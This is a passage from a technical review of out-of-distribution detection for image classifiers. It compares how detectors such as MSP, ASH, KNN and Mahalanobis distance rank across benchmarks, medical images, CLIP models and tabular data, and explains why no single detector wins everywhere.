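| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
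| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points, ViM by 4.3 and maximum logit by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH trails MSP by 0.3 points, ViM matches it and maximum logit beats it by 0.7. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, from maximum cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and the weights for each class.

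Much of the newer detectors' improvement over MSP on OpenImage-O most likely came from differences between Flickr photographs and ImageNet photographs. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why they improved less on ImageNet-OOD, because MSP leaves more room for improvement there. But the two outlier datasets also differ in content, and newer detectors might be better at noticing unfamiliar animals, which ImageNet-OOD would not measure. All 13 networks tested were convolutional, so the result may not hold for vision transformers.

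Every detector scores below chance in the last two columns, though MSP comes closest to chance. KNN's 26.3% means that it rates a sketch of a familiar object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one in about 74% of pairs. If a deployed system receives both sketches of known objects and new objects, any threshold that flags most of the new objects will also flag most of the sketches.

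Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar pattern with other outliers. They tested the two shifts separately, with altered images of known classes as the outliers in one test and images of new classes as the outliers in the other. With a ResNet-50, replacing MSP with maximum logit raised AUROC by 6.2 points on ImageNet-R and 3.3 on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. On the easy and hard sets of new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the gain was about 0.1 point or less. Contamination in those two sets could hide a small improvement, but that objection applies much less to ImageNet-OOD.

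They also compared the largest activations in different layers of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the other six classes had early activations much like those of ID images and differed only in later layers. House numbers differed strongly in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but became more similar to ID images in later layers. A detector that combines several layers, as the original Mahalanobis detector does, could therefore pick out house numbers by their texture rather than their content.

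### Why maximum logit wins one task and loses the other

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison for failure detection, in which the detector should flag every image the classifier gets wrong. MSP came first in all five tests. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, MSP beat maximum logit by 2.8 points (86.9% to 84.1%), although maximum logit had led by 0.7 points at finding new classes. The reversal seems odd at first, because the detector should flag all the ImageNet-OOD images in both tasks.

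The difference comes from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Write $C$ for a correctly classified ID image, $W$ for a misclassified one and $N$ for an image of a new class. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the AUROC for finding new classes is

$$a\,P(N \succ C) + (1-a)\,P(N \succ W),$$

where $N \succ C$ means that the new-class image gets the higher anomaly score. For failure detection, if new classes make up a share $b$ of the images to flag, the AUROC is

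$$b\,P(N \succ C) + (1-b)\,P(W \succ C).$$

Yang and colleagues compared how MSP and maximum logit ranked each group of images. The two detectors showed almost no difference on new-class images, and MSP was slightly better at ranking correctly classified images as normal. The main difference was that maximum logit ranked misclassified ID images as more normal than MSP did. This raises $P(N \succ W)$, which helps in the first task, but lowers $P(W \succ C)$, which hurts in the second.

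A small gain in the first task can come from a larger change in $P(N \succ W)$. If a classifier is right 76% of the time, misclassified images carry only 24% of the weight in that task's AUROC, so a 0.7-point gain that comes entirely from them requires $P(N \succ W)$ to rise by about three points.

Maximum logit may therefore suit a researcher collecting photographs of new species, but for preventing mistakes it is a step backwards from MSP.

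### When the detector must accept altered images

OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests add covariate-shifted images to the ID data and keep the outliers the same. The added images are ImageNet-R, 10,000 corrupted images sampled from ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. A detector scores lower if it ranks a blurred or painted sea lion as more anomalous than an object from a new class.

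Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the near outliers for ImageNet-1K. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far outliers. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in two levels, had the smallest drop on the near outliers, from 72.9% to 66.2%, and so overtook MSP.

These averages include the ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the results on the altered images alone must be worse. For example, if altered images made up half of the enlarged ID set, MSP's AUROC on them would be about 46%, slightly below chance and close to its score on the renditions in Yang and colleagues' tests.

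Training on altered images helps somewhat. AugMix mixes altered copies of each training photograph. With a detector called SHE, it raised the full-spectrum AUROC on near outliers from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result Zhang and colleagues report. They suggest that varied training images may teach a classifier to rely less on patterns unrelated to what an object is.

Full-spectrum tests leave the outliers unaltered, unlike many real settings. Fog in front of a car's camera, for example, affects both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both ID images and outliers. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on statistics from the training images fell to an AUROC of around 50%.

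Under corruption, the features still separated ID images from outliers well along the direction between the two groups' averages, which the researchers found using the correct labels. Their detector, DART, estimates this direction from incoming images without labels, and its average AUROC on corrupted ImageNet images was at least nine points above that of the other detectors.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that DART responds to content. The outliers included Textures, Places and iNaturalist, which come from different sources than ImageNet, so the direction could partly reflect those sources. The main tests also gave DART equal numbers of ID images and outliers in every batch, which makes the average outlier much easier to estimate than if outliers were rare. Testing DART on corrupted ImageNet-OOD images would help settle whether it responds to content.

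### Which shift should a detector flag?

Two of these benchmarks treat ImageNet-R's renditions in opposite ways. Wang, Vaze and Han's covariate-shift test rewards detectors for separating them from ordinary photographs, which the energy score does with an AUROC of 87.0%. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test counts the renditions as in-distribution, so it penalises the energy score for the same behaviour.

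Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors should accept altered images, because people would not call a blurry dog unknown and because flagging such images can waste a classifier's ability to handle them. For example, if the detector flags a photo of a dog in the rain and the system therefore refuses to answer, the classifier's ability to recognise the dog goes unused.

Wang, Vaze and Han want a separate detector for each kind of shift. Their example is a car whose vision system learned to recognise cars in daylight. One detector should flag a bicycle as a new kind of object. Another should flag nighttime, because the system may make more mistakes in the dark even if every object is familiar.

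OpenOOD's own figures give some support to this second view. Its ResNet-50 was 76.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 54.4% accurate in the full-spectrum test. To score well on that test, a detector must therefore accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. A robust classifier would remove much of this conflict, but today's detectors often have to protect classifiers that are not robust.

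Failure detection is a compromise in which the detector should accept an altered image if the classifier names it correctly and flag it otherwise. Wang, Vaze and Han propose a measure based on this idea, outlier-aware accuracy. At each threshold, it is the fraction of all images that are either accepted and correctly classified, or outliers that are flagged and misclassified. With a standard ResNet-50, the average over all thresholds was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. The newer scores' advantage on ImageNet-R disappears, though the average includes many thresholds that nobody would use.

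This compromise also has drawbacks. The correct answer for an image now depends on the classifier, so a better classifier changes the test, and two detectors on different networks no longer face the same task. It also counts a lucky guess as a success. An operator may still want a warning that conditions have changed, even when the classifier's latest answer was right. A monitor could check the whole stream of images for such changes, while a separate detector decides which images to reject.

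Even with separate detectors, someone would have to decide which kind of shift each image represents, which can be difficult, as the cat shows. Suppose the dog-and-vehicle classifier controls a gate that should open for vehicles and stay closed for animals. If it treats a cat as a dog, the gate stays closed as it should, and flagging the cat would only cause a delay. If the same classifier sorts photographs for a dog breeder, accepting the cat is a mistake. The image, the network and the class names are the same in both cases, so a benchmark that labels the cat as an outlier will be wrong for the gate. ImageNet-OOD avoids the problem by leaving such classes out, which makes its results easier to interpret but less informative about cases like the cat.

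## How much do method rankings change between benchmark suites?

The choice of outlier dataset often changes the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. This matters because researchers use benchmarks mainly to decide which detector is better. A flawed dataset that lowered every detector's score by five points would do little harm, because the best detector would still come first. Researchers have measured ranking changes in comparisons that range from 16 ID-OOD pairs to 690 datasets.

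### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built their 16 pairs from three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven outlier datasets, leaving out combinations with overlapping classes. They trained a ResNet-34 on each ID dataset and compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and their own detector, POD. POD scores an image by the average squared distance between its features and those of sample images from the nearest class. They chose all settings without looking at outliers, then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

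The table counts the pairs, out of 16, on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 |
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| POD beats MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat each of the other detectors on at least 12 pairs. With a tenth of the data, it lost to each of them on most pairs, even to MSP, probably because it has to estimate a large covariance matrix from few images.

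Tajwar and colleagues emphasise that no detector beat another on all 16 pairs. That is a modest claim, since Mahalanobis distance and ODIN each beat MSP fairly dependably, on 14 pairs with the full data. The counts also give a half-point win the same weight as a ten-point win.

Mahalanobis distance went from 12 wins against ODIN to three, and this change is harder to dismiss. Both experiments used the same outlier datasets, so a ranking can reverse even when those datasets stay fixed.

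### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared 20 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, along with various training methods, and found no single winner. These are the AUROC scores (%) of four of the detectors. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from one ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
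|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ASH scores more than 12 points below MSP on both near and far outliers. On ImageNet-1K, it has the best score of all 20 detectors on both, and it beats MSP by 10.5 points on far outliers. Run-to-run variation can't explain this reversal, because ASH's standard deviation over the three CIFAR-10 runs was 1.0 points on near outliers and 2.6 on far ones.

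In the ImageNet test, KNN and ViM rank below MSP on near outliers but above it on far ones. KNN goes from 4.9 points behind MSP to about the same amount ahead, and ViM goes from 3.9 points behind to 7.5 ahead. If a researcher tested on only one kind of outlier, that choice would determine whether they recommended MSP or the other two detectors.

Part of the near-outlier result may come from the contamination in SSB-hard, which makes up half of the near-outlier average. In the vision transformer results given earlier, KNN trailed MSP by 11.4 points on SSB-hard but by only 1.4 on NINCO, which is much cleaner. If the ResNet-50 behaves similarly, most of KNN's deficit comes from SSB-hard.

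The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K tests differ in their images, classes, networks and outliers, so comparing them can't show which of these made ASH rise. OpenOOD's smaller ImageNet-200 test uses the same outlier datasets as ImageNet-1K, so the choice of outlier datasets can't explain a difference between these two. Zhang and colleagues ran MSP and ASH on both tests with seven versions of the classifier, one trained the ordinary way and six trained on images altered in different ways. On near outliers, ASH scored 0.3 to 4.8 points below MSP with all seven versions on ImageNet-200, but 1.4 to 4.7 points above it with all seven on ImageNet-1K.

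Some of these gaps are small, but they are so consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two tests still differ in the number of ID classes and in the network (a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50), and at least one of these differences must matter. The network does matter in other cases, since ASH and ReAct were the two strongest detectors on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers.

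### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested in *OpenMIBOOD* whether rankings from natural photographs carry over to medical images. They ran 24 detectors on three tasks, using 14 datasets in total. One classifier sorts small crops from microscope slides of tumours into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. Another identifies the instrument in a frame from a gallbladder operation, and the third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. The near outliers include cells from other types of cancer, instruments from other operations and brain scans that show strokes or tumours.

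The table gives AUROC (%) on near outliers, with the ImageNet-1K results from Zhang and colleagues for comparison. MDSEns is the original, multi-layer Mahalanobis detector.

| Detector | Tumour cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 49.7 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| KNN | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
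| ReAct | 57.4 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 77.4 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 76.0 |

ReAct and ASH, the leaders on ImageNet-1K, came eleventh and twelfth of 24. SCALE, a related detector that also does well on ImageNet, came tenth with an average of 59.7%. All three still beat the MSP baseline on average, but 57.6% is close to chance, and ASH was worse than chance on surgical instruments. A researcher who looked only at improvements over the baseline might miss this and think that the methods had transferred.

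MDSEns instead rose from chance level on ImageNet-1K to first place, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may mislead. MDSEns was much worse at detecting tumour cells of a different type when they came from the same scanner and institution as the ID images than when they came from a different scanner, so it seems to rely heavily on differences in how the images were made. It also learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of outliers. Gutbrod and colleagues took these examples from held-out parts of the near-outlier datasets used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well MDSEns would detect outliers from an unexpected source.

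The ranking also changes within one medical task. On surgical instruments, ViM beat ASH by 41 points on near outliers, but ASH led by 65.1% to 55.3% on far outliers, which are images of bowel polyps and eye surgery.

Gutbrod and colleagues consider ViM the closest thing to a detector that works on both medical and natural images. That seems right of the detectors they tested, but ViM scored four points below MSP on near ImageNet outliers, and its 62.7% on tumour cells would be of little use in a hospital.

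### One network trained 56 ways

The previous comparisons changed the classifier along with the data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture and training dataset fixed, testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The training recipes differed, and included adversarial training and various ways of altering or mixing the training images. The outliers came from OpenOOD's five outlier datasets for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale pictures (digits and clothing), and the synthetic images in NINCO's unit tests.

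For each network, they ranked the detectors by average AUROC. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), so even it often ranked several places below first. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses feature statistics from many layers, averaged 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The intervals overlap, but this alone doesn't show that the detectors are equally good, because both ran on the same networks.

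Krumpl and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of outlier (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variation, which mostly reflects how hard each category is and so raises or lowers all detectors' scores together. The combination of training recipe and detector accounted for 21%, much more than the detector alone. This share is more relevant to rankings because it measures how far some detectors suit some recipes better than others. It rose to 33% when they left out the near outliers, on which all the detectors struggled.

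SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the ResNet-50 trained with the standard recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these detectors are over-specialised, since researchers probably developed and tested them on that network. GRAM and fDBD, which uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, had lower best scores but varied less. Krumpl and colleagues still recommend the top detectors on established benchmarks for a classifier trained with the standard recipe, but suggest detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, for one trained with heavier regularisation.

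GRAM ranks surprisingly high here given its OpenOOD results. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, its AUROC was 61.7% on near outliers and 79.7% on far ones, well below MSP on both. Some of its rise probably comes from other detectors' performance falling more on the newer recipes. But three of the eight outlier sets used by Krumpl and colleagues consist of digits, clothing or synthetic images, which OpenOOD's ImageNet test doesn't include. These may be easy to detect from early layers, which GRAM uses, so including them could raise its rank even on a single network.

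### Seventeen ID datasets and three vision-language models

De la Jara and colleagues varied the ID data instead. They tested seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID datasets, including images of birds, food, satellite views and paintings. The only unfamiliar detector is GL-MCM, which adds evidence from parts of the image to MCM. The table gives FPR95 (%, lower is better) for six of the datasets, along with the mean and worst result over 16. The researchers excluded the 17th from the mean and worst result because its images also appeared among the outliers.

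| ID data | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| Birds | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Paintings | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 83 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 15 | 70 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 36 |
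| Mean of 16 | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector accepted more than 80% of the outliers on at least one ID dataset. Mahalanobis distance has the best mean, yet it accepted 96% of the outliers when the ID data was ImageNet-1K. Someone who chose a detector from the ImageNet row would reject it and would also prefer MSP to maximum logit. But with birds as the ID data, MSP accepted 77% of the outliers, while maximum logit accepted 2%.

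The table also shows some regularity. Mahalanobis distance or NegLabel had the lowest FPR95, alone or tied, on 13 of the 16 datasets, and MSP, energy and MCM never did. The first two methods need information that the others don't: a sample of ID images for Mahalanobis distance and a word list for NegLabel. A practitioner who has a suitable sample of ID images therefore has some reason to try Mahalanobis distance early, despite its failure on ImageNet.

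These results need careful interpretation because most of the ID datasets don't have their own outliers. Only the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST tests use the outliers that OpenOOD assigns to them. De la Jara and colleagues tested the rest against the ImageNet outliers without removing overlapping classes, so a bird photograph could count as an outlier for a bird classifier. They describe these as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes. The 0% for Mahalanobis distance on satellite images shows that it can tell satellite images from ordinary photographs, which is much easier than detecting an unfamiliar kind of land use.

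In a separate test, De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need neither a sample of ID images nor an external word list. The best detector changed with the model in seven of 13 settings, counting six visual styles of one dataset as a single setting.

Few of these changes seem to come from near-ties. In 33 of the 39 combinations of setting and model, the winner came first with an estimated probability above 95%. This estimate accounts for chance in which test images were sampled but not for the choice of outlier datasets, so a different set of outliers could still produce a different winner.

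### Seven detectors and 690 datasets

Image benchmarks have too few datasets to measure how much a ranking depends on which datasets researchers choose. Tabular anomaly detection, which uses data such as transaction records or machine readings, has many more. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski et al., 2026) compares seven simple detectors, including a version of KNN, on 690 tabular datasets.

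They treated a benchmark as a set of choices about datasets, the evaluation metric, the detectors' settings and the random seeds. By default, each simulated benchmark used 100 datasets drawn at random from the 690. To isolate one kind of choice, they varied it 100 times and kept the rest fixed. They then measured how much the detectors' ranks moved, using a quantity they call rank instability:

$$\sigma_{\text{rank}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{detectors}}\Big(\operatorname{std}_{\text{benchmarks}}\big(\text{rank of the detector in the benchmark}\big)\Big)$$

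Instability is the standard deviation of each detector's rank across the simulated benchmarks, averaged over the detectors. It is zero if every benchmark gives the same ranks. The reported ranks are fractions, which suggests that a detector's rank in one benchmark is an average over datasets. For example, if a detector has an average rank of 3.1 in half of the benchmarks and 3.7 in the other half, its standard deviation is 0.3. If a second detector has an average rank of 4.0 in half and 4.4 in the other half, its standard deviation is 0.2, and the instability of the pair is 0.25.

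Klüttermann and colleagues found an instability of about 0.34, which is larger than it sounds because the seven detectors ranked close together. Their overall average ranks spanned only 1.51, from 3.37 for KNN, the best, to 4.88 for CBLOF, a cluster-based detector.

If the seven detectors were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 0.25 ranks apart. By a rough calculation that assumes ranks vary independently and follow a normal distribution, an instability of 0.34 would then put the weaker of two neighbours ahead in about 30% of benchmarks, and the worst detector ahead of the best in well under 1%.

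Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 simulated benchmarks. HBOS, which uses histograms, came first in only one, and CBLOF in none. Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that anyone can make a reasonably good detector look like the best by trying a few benchmarks, which took at most eight random attempts in their experiments. Eight is presumably an average, since a detector that wins one benchmark in eight still has about a one-in-three chance of losing eight in a row.

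The number of datasets and the detectors' settings affected the ranking most. The choice between two common metrics mattered less, and random seeds hardly mattered. Klüttermann and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 200 datasets, which reduced the instability to about 0.2. Adding more datasets helped less and less because the other choices still changed the ranking. They also recommend testing several settings for each detector instead of a single hand-picked one.

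Even with 200 datasets, by the same rough calculation, the weaker of two neighbouring detectors in the ranking would still score higher about 20% of the time. The experiment may also underestimate how much rankings change, because all the simulated benchmarks came from one collection. Two random selections of 200 datasets out of 690 have 58 in common on average, whereas two research groups assembling their own collections might have fewer in common or use quite different kinds of data.

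Researchers who work on images can't easily follow the advice. OpenOOD has six outlier datasets for each of its CIFAR tests and five for ImageNet-1K, and each new ID dataset usually requires training another classifier. The figure of 200 comes from simple detectors on tabular data, so it may not apply to deep networks. But nothing in the image results suggests that five or six outlier datasets are enough to rank detectors that score within a few points of each other.

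### When is a reversal real?

How often the best detector changes between datasets depends partly on the metric. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* lists the best of 21 detectors on each of 11 older outlier datasets, using the same network throughout. Seven different detectors have the best FPR95 on at least one dataset, but only three have the best AUROC on any, so counting winners by FPR95 alone would exaggerate how much the rankings change. Mahalanobis++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to length one, has the best AUROC on six of the 11 datasets. It also has the best FPR95 on NINCO and on the pool of cleaned images from the older datasets.

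Small test sets add noise. If a detector is tested on $n$ randomly chosen outliers, the standard error of its FPR95 is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

or 1.95 points for the 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. On that dataset, the best detector for a ResNet-50 beat the runner-up by 2.1 points, which is about 14 images.

Whether such a lead is real depends on the images where the two detectors disagree. The standard error for one detector isn't enough to judge this, because both are run on the same images and make many of the same mistakes. If they disagreed on 60 images, a lead of 14 would mean a split of 37 to 23, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. A different detector could easily win on another 655 images of the same kind.

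Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier deal with this by reporting a top group of detectors instead of a single winner. They first use the Friedman test to check whether the detectors' average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, pairwise comparisons identify a top group whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the winner and from each other. A change of order within this group doesn't count as a reversal.

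The top groups still changed. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the leading class and its rivals did best on near outliers, while detectors that use the geometry of the features, such as NNGuide and fDBD, became more competitive on far outliers. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leaders were mainly detectors that measure how much of an image's features lies outside the usual directions of variation, such as ViM. These results are based on the errors that remain among accepted inputs, so they aren't directly comparable with AUROC rankings. The groups may also be too small, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. Such a correction would keep every reported member in its group but might add some excluded detectors.

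Some detectors also do badly almost everywhere, as HBOS and CBLOF did on tabular data. In OpenOOD's main results, RankFeat and MDSEns had a lower AUROC than MSP on both near and far outliers for all four ID datasets. OpenGAN, which trains a separate network to recognise outliers, did worse than MSP on all three ID datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it. Researchers have good reason to leave these three out of a shortlist for ordinary photographs. The one striking exception is MDSEns's first place on the medical images, but this is hard to count as success at finding new content because MDSEns is sensitive to the scanner.

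## Why does no single detector win everywhere?

Contaminated labels and small test sets explain some of the ranking changes between benchmark suites. But rankings would still change with perfect labels and unlimited test images, as two small invented datasets show.

### Two datasets to draw on paper

Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of two-dimensional points. On each, they compared MSP, computed from a linear classifier, with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches sort the ID test points into their two classes without error.

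The first dataset has 100 points of class 1 in a tight cluster around (−10, −10), 100 points of class 2 around (−2, −2), and 40 outliers around (6.5, 6.5). All three clusters lie on the same diagonal. The classifier's boundary crosses that diagonal near (−6, −6), roughly halfway between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from the boundary. The ID points are about 6 units from it and the outliers about 18, so MSP ranks every outlier as more normal than every ID point, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance detector scores 100% because the outliers are about 12 units from the nearest class.

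In the second dataset, class 1 has nine points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5), plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). Class 2 has 15 points on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). Half of the ID points serve as training data. Ten outliers lie around the origin, between the stray points and class 2. MSP scores 100% because the outliers are closer to the boundary than any ID point. The distance detector scores 32.5% because the outliers are only about one unit from the stray points, while a test point on the class 1 circle is at least 1.7 units from its nearest neighbour on that circle.

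A small change to the distance detector reverses this result again. If it uses POD's score, the average squared distance to the nearest class, its AUROC on the second dataset rises to 100%, because averaging reduces the effect of the six strays. If it averages over both classes instead, its AUROC falls to 0%, because the outliers lie between the classes, so they are closer on average to all the data than the ID points are.

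The same choice matters for real images. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, averaging within the nearest class gave an AUROC of 76.2% on house numbers, while averaging over all classes gave 44.1%. On LSUN scenes, averaging over all classes did better, with 82.7% compared to 77.4%.

Tajwar and colleagues designed the toy datasets to produce a reversal, so the datasets can't show how often such arrangements occur in practice, but they do show that a reversal can happen even when the test isn't flawed.

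### Level and sharpness

Detectors that use only the logits can disagree for a similar reason. De la Jara and colleagues separate two signals in the logits: level and sharpness. Level is the largest logit, which measures how strongly an input matches its best class. Sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit, which measures how much better the input matches that class than the others.

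Consider three invented images and a classifier with three classes:

| Image | Logits | Level | Sharpness | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 97.6% | −6.02 |
| B | 3, −1, −2 | 3 | 3 | 97.6% | −3.02 |
| C | 6, 5, 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 57.6% | −6.55 |

Each of image B's logits is 3 lower than image A's. This shift doesn't change the MSP score, but it raises the energy by 3, which makes B the most anomalous of the three images by energy. Image C is the most anomalous by MSP but the most normal by energy. If A is a typical ID image, energy will do better on outliers like B and MSP on outliers like C.

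In CLIP, the logits are similarities between an image and the class names, and they vary over a narrow range. This makes the two signals easy to isolate. MCM, the basic CLIP detector, divides the $K$ logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. When $T$ is much larger than the range of the logits, its normality score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c f_c - \bar f\right),$$

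where $\bar f$ is the average logit. MCM therefore measures sharpness and discards level. In De la Jara and colleagues' main tests, replacing MCM with sharpness itself changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points.

For energy, the corresponding approximation is

$$E \approx -\ln K - \bar f - \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

With CLIP, energy thus reflects the average match over all class names, whereas maximum logit reflects the best match. This explains why the two scores, which are closely related on an ordinary classifier, gave such different results in the CLIP comparison.

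The signal that works best depends on the ID data. An ImageNet photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the others, while a distant outlier doesn't, so the gap between the best match and the rest separates the two groups. A bird photograph probably matches many of the 200 bird names fairly well, which makes this gap less useful. But it still matches them much more strongly than a photograph without a bird does, which explains why maximum logit did far better than MCM on the bird data. Satellite images match none of CLIP's text descriptions much better than the others, not even the correct one, so MCM failed on them.

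The list of class names also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues tested subsets of the ImageNet classes, maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Adding class names can therefore change a ranking, even if the detectors and the outliers stay the same.

This account explains the reversals better than it predicts them. A developer can measure level and sharpness on ID images, but which of them separates those images from outliers also depends on the outliers. Neither signal helped much on paintings, where all five detectors that rely only on class names accepted most of the outliers.

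### What the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues make the more general criticism that detectors don't directly measure what a user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose. Unusual features and classifier uncertainty often coincide with a difference in distribution, but nothing in the classifier's training guarantees that they will.

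In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then tested with dogs as outliers. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. To classify cats, the network only had to tell them from vehicles, so it didn't need to learn what distinguishes them from dogs. A better scoring formula can't recover a difference that the features don't contain.

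To measure this problem on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate the features of ID images from those of outliers. It was trained with the correct labels, which an ordinary detector never gets, and tested on held-out images. They ran the test with four ImageNet networks and three outlier datasets, and even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets. They call the shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible because no detector that uses those features could remove it.

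A detector could in principle beat the oracle, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, while Mahalanobis distance and KNN can draw curved ones. In a separate comparison, however, the best of six standard detectors performed worse than the oracle on ImageNet-OOD for every model, including the largest. The oracle's error is a useful estimate of the missing information but not a proven limit on detector performance.

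The remaining errors come largely from giving weight to the wrong features. For the two vision transformers, choosing Mahalanobis distance's feature directions with the help of the test outliers, as described earlier, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the detector didn't use the right directions. ID images can be used to measure how much each direction varies among familiar inputs, but not to determine where an unfamiliar input will differ. Directions chosen for one outlier dataset also made detection of others worse, so a developer can't rely on a single set. ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance are designed to choose better directions from ID data alone, but on ImageNet-OOD they gave the transformers little or no improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

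The evidence about logits is more mixed. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably have low confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as ID data, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was low, at about 60%. This supports their claim that an unclear label is different from an unfamiliar input.

Li and colleagues give a weaker example of the opposite error, in which the classifier is too confident about outliers. They cite the "striped" images in Textures, on which logit-based detectors did no better than chance. But many of those images show zebras, so the classifier's confidence may often be justified.

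They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors accepted more than 95% of inputs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI as ID, while a detector that ignored its input would accept 95%. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its sentences isn't clearly a mistake. QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers, is the better example of detectors failing.

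Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters doesn't solve the problem either. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited ID data, even though outliers would still exist. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian output layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

An indirect signal can work well, as many benchmark results show, but only when the outliers happen to differ from the ID data in ways that the signal measures. Li and colleagues' experiments support this conclusion, which is narrower than their own claim that using a classifier trained only on ID data to find outliers is fundamentally flawed.

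### What no amount of ID data can settle

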